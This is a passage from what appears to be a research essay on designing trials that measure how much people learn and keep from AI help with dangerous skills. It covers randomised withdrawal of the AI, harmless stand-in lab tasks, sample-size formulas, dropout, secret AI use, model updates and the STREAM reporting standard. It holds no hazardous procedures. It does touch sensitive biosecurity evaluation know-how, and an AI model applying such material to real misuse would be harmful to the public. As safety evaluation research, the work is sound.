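- The four success rates hold for real attackers, and access to the AI doesn't change how many people try.

The last assumption is the weakest for misuse, since an AI may attract people who would otherwise never have started.

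The break-even point is also sensitive to error in the retained effect, which may be hard to estimate precisely. Suppose assisted uplift is 25 points. If the true retained effect is −15, the AI lowers success whenever *q* is below 3/8, but if it is +5, the AI raises success at every value of *q*. Researchers should report a range of break-even points rather than only the central estimate.

### What should people have during the later test?

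A closed-book test would measure what a person remembers, but it could badly underestimate what she can do with the internet, her notes and perhaps an older open-weight model on her own computer. Researchers could let some people use only the web during the test and let others use both the web and an older open-weight model.

This choice could reverse the result. Suppose that 30 percent of the people who practised with the newer AI succeed when they fall back on an older one, compared with 15 percent when they have no AI. Compared with people who never have any AI, the expected uplift becomes:

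45q + 30(1 − q) − 20 = 10 + 15q

This is positive at every value of *q*. The 5-point loss has become a 10-point gain, even though nobody has learned more.

If anyone can download the older model, though, the comparison group should arguably have it too. The trial would then measure what the new model adds to what people already have. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that updating the comparison in this way creates a "boiling frog" problem, because each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total danger has grown a great deal. Keeping one group with no AI guards against this. OpenAI does something similar in its biology threshold by comparing its models with the tools of 2021.

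A trial's designers also have to decide whether people can use their notes and saved chats during the test. Allowing them makes the test more realistic, but someone who copies an old answer hasn't shown that she learned it. The simplest solution is to have everyone do one part of the test without notes or saved chats and a second part with them.

The test tasks should be new but no harder than the practice tasks. Researchers can write two sets, give half the participants one set at the start and the other at the end, and reverse the order for the rest, so that any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out. The assisted and unassisted tests must also be the same kind. Fan analysed data on 181 university students who scored much higher on assignments, when AI was available, than in supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and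 how much they counted, so the gap couldn't be attributed to AI.

Fan requires the outcome to be measured without assistance, after a delay, and with a test of transfer included. Trattner suggests a delay of 7 to 14 days, with later tests for tools that people use repeatedly, because a test after one week can't establish what they will be able to do in six months. If the same people take every test, they get more practice each time. Testing different people after a week and after three months avoids this but needs more participants.

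To measure transfer, Trattner proposes tasks at three distances from the practice: a similar claim from the same field, a claim from the same field that needs a different kind of evidence, and a claim from another field that can be checked the same way. In a laboratory trial, people might use a familiar technique on a different harmless sample as the near task. For the far task, they might work out why an unfamiliar but also harmless procedure had failed. Someone who had memorized the AI's instructions could do well on the near task but poorly on the far one.

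### Taking the AI away at a random time

Many trials remove the AI at the same point for everyone, which makes it hard to separate the effect of losing it from the effect of time. Trattner describes a study of health claims in which two groups judged four claims with an AI and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 69.2 percent in one group and from 92.1 to 64.3 percent in the other. Losing the AI is the obvious explanation for the fall, though tiredness could have made it look larger and practice could have made it look smaller, because the unassisted claims always came last.

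In a second experiment, He and colleagues also took their AI away at a fixed point, after 15 of 30 scans. They avoided this problem by comparing different people on the same scans. On the last 15, trainees who had just lost the AI were right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 77.8 percent for trainees who had never had it. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show what would have happened if trainees had lost the AI after five scans or 25.

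Researchers could randomize when people lose the AI to test whether losing it lowers performance more after longer use. In an eight-week trial, for example, everyone in the AI group could start with the AI, and from the third week a weekly draw could decide who lost it permanently. Everyone would do a short new task each week. Researchers could compare people who had just lost the AI with people who still had it, in the same week and on the same task, and see whether the performance gap is larger after six weeks of use than after two.

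Researchers could also follow people after they lose access to the AI. Those who were only discouraged by the loss should soon catch up with the people who practised without AI from the start, while those who never learned the skill should stay behind.

Withdrawing the AI on a random date resembles a ban or an outage more closely than withdrawing it on an announced date, because people can't prepare for it. But participants who know that the AI may disappear any week might save more of its answers than someone who expects to keep it. Researchers should therefore match what they tell participants about the withdrawal to what a real user would know, as far as honest consent allows. Trattner also advises against withholding help from people making real, high-stakes decisions, and suggests simulations instead.

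Companies could supply some of this evidence cheaply. An expert consulted by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that firms often introduce new tools in stages anyway, which lets researchers compare people who have a tool with people still waiting for it. A company retiring a model could make the same comparison by switching it off first for a randomly chosen group.

### Measuring what people can do with their hands

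A written test would leave out much of what matters in a laboratory, so at least part of the final test has to be done at the bench. Romero-Severson and colleagues set criteria for bench tasks after their trial at Los Alamos. In order of importance, a task should be safe, hard enough that few people succeed without AI, representative of the threat, divisible into separate parts, and possible to score without relying on an observer's opinion.

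A task must be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong. It must also be hard enough, because a trial can't detect much uplift if nearly everyone in the comparison group succeeds. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that their own task was too easy, although the expert help they gave may have made it look easier than it was. They suggest making a task harder with time limits, missing materials or wrongly labelled samples.

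Dividing the task into parts matters even more when researchers want to measure learning. When each step depends on the one before, a participant who fails the first can't show whether she could do the fourth. If researchers give her a correctly prepared sample at the start of each part, she can attempt them all. They could also test how well participants choose materials separately from how well they work with them. That would have avoided the confusion over the DNA task in the Active Site trial, where choosing the wrong materials looked like a lack of manual skill.

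Scores should come from instruments, clocks and counts of mistakes where possible, because pass marks alone don't record how well each person performed. About 80 percent of each group in the Active Site trial learned to measure tiny volumes of liquid, so a pass-or-fail retest might find no difference between the groups. Each person's average measurement error could still show that one group had become less accurate. Hong and colleagues set a halfway milestone for each task, but most came late in the procedure and could not distinguish people who had made good progress from people who had barely begun. Their later analysis of individual steps was more informative.

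An unassisted bench test could take one afternoon. A participant might repeat one technique she had practised, try one she hadn't, and find the fault in a failed experiment that the staff had prepared. The fault-finding task is worth including because AI users fell furthest behind on debugging in Shen and Tamkin's trial of programmers.

### How well do people learn next?

A test can also measure how ready people are to learn. The usual test of transfer gives someone a new problem to solve alone, without books, colleagues or the chance to try something, see the result and revise it. Bransford and Schwartz, in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), argued that this is too narrow. They proposed looking at *preparation for future learning*, or how well earlier experience equips a person to learn something new when resources are available.

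In slides for a talk, Schwartz illustrates the difference by imagining two ways to assess Harvard and high-school students on the causes of the seasons. One asks for an explanation on the spot, and the other gives students a day to learn it. Many students in both groups might get the explanation wrong on the spot, but the groups could differ after a day with a library. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, a follow-up to the 1999 chapter, reports that a group of school superintendents similarly wanted their pupils to be able to "learn for themselves".

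At the end of an AI trial, researchers could give everyone two days to work on an unfamiliar, harmless technique, using the web, a manual and materials. Everyone would take the same test at the end of the second day, and the researchers would compare the scores of people who had originally practised with the AI and those who had practised without it.

The result could differ from that of an ordinary unassisted test in either direction. People who practised with the AI might remember fewer steps but know the right terms to search for and what a good result looks like, so they would start behind and catch up quickly. Or they might remember the steps but make slow progress once something went wrong, because the AI had always found their mistakes for them.

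For misuse, a test that gives people more time after they lose the AI may be more realistic. An attacker who loses access can search the web, repeat a failed step and try again the following week. If 15 percent of such people succeed on the first day without the AI and 35 percent after two more weeks of work, the first figure alone would greatly overstate the effectiveness of a ban.

The Active Site trial already has most of what such a test needs, since its participants had to teach themselves almost everything. But the trial had no earlier phase before its eight weeks in the laboratory, so it measured how well novices learned, not how well earlier use of an AI had prepared them. After a period of practice, researchers could run a shorter version in which everyone works on a new technique without AI.

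Such a test takes longer than an ordinary one, and its results would probably be noisier, because more can go right or wrong over two days. Researchers could also let a random half of the participants use the AI while they learned the new technique. If people who had practised with it before then learned faster than people using it for the first time, they would have become better at learning from an AI, a skill that no unassisted test could detect.

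## What makes retained learning hard to measure for dangerous skills?

A trial can measure retained learning only if participants learn something that lasts, so a trial of a dangerous skill has to teach them that skill. Suppose two groups of 200 people practise a task that would help someone build a weapon, and a month later 10 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other can do it alone. The difference is a clear result, but the researchers have trained 60 people to do the task.

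A trial of assisted performance can also teach people, though that isn't its aim. When the trial ends, the researchers can switch off the AI and destroy the plans and samples, but they can't erase what participants remember. Every extra test of memory also gives participants more practice.

### Harmless stand-in tasks

Researchers replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones that call for similar skills. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus and designed the tasks so that they didn't form a single project. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They acknowledge that their results can't show whether a novice could complete a whole project of this kind. Romero-Severson and colleagues would go further and rule out any task whose materials become hazardous when mixed, even if the instructions never call for mixing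 them.

A stand-in task that more closely resembles the dangerous one gives better evidence about it, but also teaches more of the dangerous skill. Someone who has learned to keep cells alive for a harmless experiment can do the same for a harmful one. Universities teach cell culture to many students every year, so a trial adds little risk by teaching it to a few more. Teaching a rare skill that few legitimate jobs require would be harder to justify.

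*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check whether a task is a good enough stand-in for a dangerous one. Researchers would rate tasks on 18 features, such as the expertise and materials they require, and calculate how similar any two tasks are. They would then test whether AI's effect on one task predicts its effect on another.

Fully checking a stand-in task requires measuring AI's effect on the dangerous task, which the stand-in was meant to avoid. In practice, researchers would have to test the method on pairs of harmless tasks and assume that it also works for dangerous ones. The method is also still preliminary. In one worked example, a stand-in with a similarity score of 0.78 has an 88 percent chance of being valid, but Vaccaro and colleagues made up the numbers in the formula for illustration. With those numbers, even a task with a similarity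 of zero would have a 68 percent chance. "Valid" here can mean a correlation as low as 0.25, which would explain only about 6 percent of the variation in AI's effects.

For retained learning, people also need to forget the stand-in about as fast as they would forget the dangerous skill. Neither proposal covers this.

Even a good stand-in task represents only one way of causing harm. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Another, working on a cybersecurity study, worried that nobody would care about the result if the simulated network wasn't realistic. The experts suggested that research groups build a shared library of tasks and ask specialists, before anyone sees the results, how well a task represents the threat.

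### Ethical review and limits on publication

An ethics board approved Hong and colleagues' plan and all later changes to it. Ethics boards mainly protect participants, but the greater danger here is to everyone else, so the trial also had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security. The advisory board considered the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend formal ethical review even for American researchers without federal funding, who may not need it.

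Researchers could also reduce the risk by using only their own employees or people with a security clearance, as some organisations do. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that such people may know much more than the attackers they represent. Someone who already knows most of a skill has less to learn from an AI, so the trial could underestimate how much a novice would retain.

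Secrecy makes the evidence harder to judge. Paskov and colleagues' experts discussed 16 studies and expected three of them to stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons. One expert complained that AI companies' reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week for a task. If researchers withhold the trials in which people learned the most, retained learning will look smaller in the public record than it is.

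The experts suggested giving full details to a few trusted reviewers and a summary to everyone else. STREAM similarly advises developers to show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and to publish a statement from that body. Researchers should rarely need to hide the length of the retention interval or what participants could use during the test, since neither would help an attacker.

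### How many people does a trial need?

Researchers usually plan a trial to have a 5 percent chance of finding a difference if the AI made none (a *5 percent significance level*) and an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a given size if the AI did make one (*80 percent power*).

For a difference of *d* standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

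The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.42 SD | 89 |
| 0.28 SD | 200 |
| 0.21 SD | 356 |
| 20% against 40% | 78 |
| 10% against 20% | 196 |
| 5% against 10% | 431 |

The Middlebury students who had used AI were 0.28 SD ahead on the same day and 0.21 SD ahead a week later. Detecting an effect that has shrunk this much takes nearly twice as many participants.

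Dropout also increases the number of people a trial must recruit. In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants (16 percent) left early or missed too many sessions. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 238 people per group (200 / 0.84) to finish with 200, or about 950 people for the four-group design.

Few trials are that large. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two groups, a trial has 80 percent power only for differences of at least 0.53 SD. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes two laboratory experiments in which German students learned the programming language Python. The estimated effects of AI were 0.25 SD among 107 students and 0.42 SD among 69, and neither was statistically significant. If the true effect in the smaller experiment was 0.42 SD and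 the groups were equal in size, the experiment had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting that effect.

Vaccaro and colleagues think 80 percent power is too low for safety research, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend at least 95 percent, which would raise the sample from 200 people per group to about 330. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They recommend an equivalence test instead, in which researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then test whether the results rule it out. A company would need such a test to claim that its model leaves people with no dangerous skills.

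Hong and colleagues' plan needed fewer participants partly because they tested only whether AI improved success. That is appropriate for a study of assisted performance where the concern is that AI helps. A study of retained learning has to test for losses as well as gains, which requires about a quarter more participants at 80 percent power.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power. They say that people differ too much in ability and motivation, and that researchers learn more by closely watching how participants use the AI. Their ten-person study partly supports this, since its observations were more useful than its success rates. But watching someone work with an AI doesn't show what she will remember next month, or what she would have remembered without it. Answering those questions requires comparing groups, and the results are unreliable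 when the groups are small.

### When almost everyone fails

A trial needs 78 people per group to detect a doubling in success rate from 20 to 40 percent, but 431 per group to detect a doubling from 5 to 10 percent. With only 78 per group, a rise from 5 to 10 percent would mean about four successes in one group and eight in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

This happened in the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues used simulations based on pilot work to predict that 18.8 percent of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 percent would with it. Both rates were below 7 percent. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A larger pilot might have revealed the problem in time to set easier tasks.

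Low success rates also distort ratios. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing performance with AI by performance without it. If some people succeed with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. But in a small trial of a hard task, one lucky participant in the AI group could trigger the warning.

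Counting how many steps each person completes gives more information than recording only whether they finish them all. Suppose step scores follow a bell curve, 5 percent of the comparison group finish every step, and AI raises everyone's score by 0.42 standard deviations. The share who finish would then rise to about 11 percent. Detecting that rise would take more than 300 people per group, compared with 89 per group for detecting the change in the average score.

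Progress through the early steps may matter little if nobody completes the last one. A trial should therefore report both how far participants get and whether they finish, especially if the threat model requires a finished product.

Retesting only the participants who succeeded during practice, as researchers may be tempted to do when few succeed, would bias the comparison. If the AI helped some weaker participants succeed, the successful AI users would be less able on average than the people who succeeded alone. They might then do worse on the later test even if using the AI had not harmed their learning.

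### People who don't come back

Dropout distorts the comparison more when it differs between the groups. Suppose 100 people practise with AI and 100 without it, and 20 in each group could pass a later unassisted test. Everyone who practised without AI returns for the test, but 20 people in the AI group who would have failed stay away because they feel lost without the AI. The pass rates are then 20 out of 80 (25 percent) for the AI group and 20 out of 100 (20 percent) for the other, so the AI seems to have helped.

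In the Active Site trial, 13 people dropped out of the AI group and 12 out of the internet-only group. But the trial ended when practice ended, and a follow-up weeks later would have required people to return after their regular paid sessions had stopped.

Some experts suggested giving extra weight to the remaining participants who resemble those who left. This works only if the researchers recorded the characteristics that made people leave, and they could easily miss a loss of confidence after the AI is taken away. A simple check is to count all the missing people first as failures and then as successes, which in the example puts the AI group's pass rate between 20 and 40 percent. Paying people to attend the later test, whatever their score, should also reduce dropout.

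### Secret AI use and extra practice

Some people will use AI in a test that forbids it. Suppose 15 percent of people who practised with an AI would succeed without it and 45 percent with it. If 11 percent of them cheat, as in the AI group on Middlebury's first test, the measured success rate is:

0.89 × 15 + 0.11 × 45 = 18.3 percent

If the comparison group's rate is 20 percent and nobody in that group cheats, a real loss of 5 percentage points would look like a loss of less than 2 points.

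Besides restricted laptops and an amnesty, Paskov and colleagues' experts recommended monitoring participants and keeping the groups apart. They also pointed out that bonuses for success make volunteers try harder, as a determined attacker would, but give them a reason to cheat. A supervised laboratory test offers some protection against cheating, because participants have to produce a sample that staff can measure.

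What people do between the tests is harder to control. Hong and colleagues banned participants from studying the tasks outside the laboratory, and their study devices worked only during sessions. Extending such a ban over the retention interval would make forgetting easier to measure, but a real attacker who had lost access to the AI would probably keep practising. Researchers could instead allow ordinary study and ask participants to keep a record of it. If those who had used AI then studied more, their higher scores would partly be an indirect effect of the AI.

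A test given right after practice also gives people extra practice before a later test. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 people took a quiz at the end of a programming session and again 48 hours later. Those who had worked without AI scored higher both times. The gap in scores stayed the same, so the researchers concluded that the groups forgot at the same rate.

But both groups had already taken the quiz once, which may have reduced how much they forgot. One question asked them to recall a line of their own code. Among those who had worked without AI, the share who recalled it accurately fell from 85 to 65 percent, while among AI users it fell only from 48 to 45 percent. With so few people, this difference may be due to chance. A group tested only after 48 hours would have shown how much the first quiz affected later scores.

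Trattner's remedy is to give the first test to only a random part of each group. This requires more participants, but for a dangerous skill it has the advantage that fewer people get extra practice.

### Models that change during the trial

AI companies often update or replace models, sometimes without telling users. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model chosen for a cybersecurity study had begun refusing more requests while the team was still preparing, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If a change like this reaches everyone in the AI group at the same time, the comparison with the other group is still fair. But the trial measures the effect of a changing service, and researchers can't tell what people learned from each version.

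Hong and colleagues deliberately gave participants new models as they came out. GPT-5 arrived on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the end of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. This was realistic, but participants had done most of their practice with older models. The experts' preferred solution is for companies to guarantee researchers a fixed version of a model for the whole study.

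An unassisted follow-up doesn't need the model, so researchers can still test what people learned from a model that its developer has withdrawn.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

The first version of STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting *benchmarks*, which are sets of test questions for the model itself. For trials with people, it offers only preliminary advice. It asks researchers to report:

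- how they chose the task, and whether specialists helped
- how they recruited participants, and what experience those people had
- which differences the trial was large enough to detect
- how they prevented cheating and contact between the groups
- which models people used, with what training, and whether safeguards were on

This would help readers judge most of the problems above. STREAM also warns that what novices learn over days may differ greatly from what they learn over months, and that long studies may not be feasible before a release. But it doesn't call for a test without the AI, so researchers could follow all of this advice and still measure only assisted performance.

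### When the release is days away

According to the METR account of the Active Site trial, companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. A retention interval of one or two weeks could use up all of that time, before counting the weeks of practice. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

Education researchers face the same pressure. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The researchers measured only immediate gains because they expected the AI tutors to be out of date by the time long-term results were published. Following up such a large sample would also have cost more.

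A company has a good case for skipping the follow-up before a release, because the result would probably not change its immediate decision. If hardly any novices succeed with the AI after weeks of practice, few are likely to succeed without it. If many succeed with it, the company already has a reason to strengthen its safeguards, whatever the novices would remember later.

This argument supports postponing the follow-up rather than cancelling it. A company that plans to release a closed model and tighten the safeguards later needs to know how much users will still be able to do then. Before the release, it could ask participants for permission to test them again, and it could run the unassisted test a month after the release. The developer of an open-weight model can't act on a result that arrives after the release, so if its case for release depends on people learning little from the model,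 it needs that evidence beforehand.

Outdated results are also less of a concern for dangerous skills, because people keep what they learned from an old model after a new one replaces it. Old results are less reliable for predicting what people will learn from the new model, which might explain things better or do so much of the work that people learn less.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and occasionally running further trials to check the predictions. This could work for assisted performance once there are enough comparable trials, but there are no misuse trials from which to predict retained learning.

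The METR account also mentions the possibility of a continuous trial that recruits new participants as models come out. If researchers added a delayed test, one group could take it while the next was still practising. Each release decision could then draw on recent evidence about retention, though that evidence would come from a slightly older model.

STREAM asks companies to disclose how long their staff had to consider test results before a release, and what results would have changed their conclusions. A company that postpones a follow-up test could also disclose the date of that test and the result that would make it tighten its safeguards.
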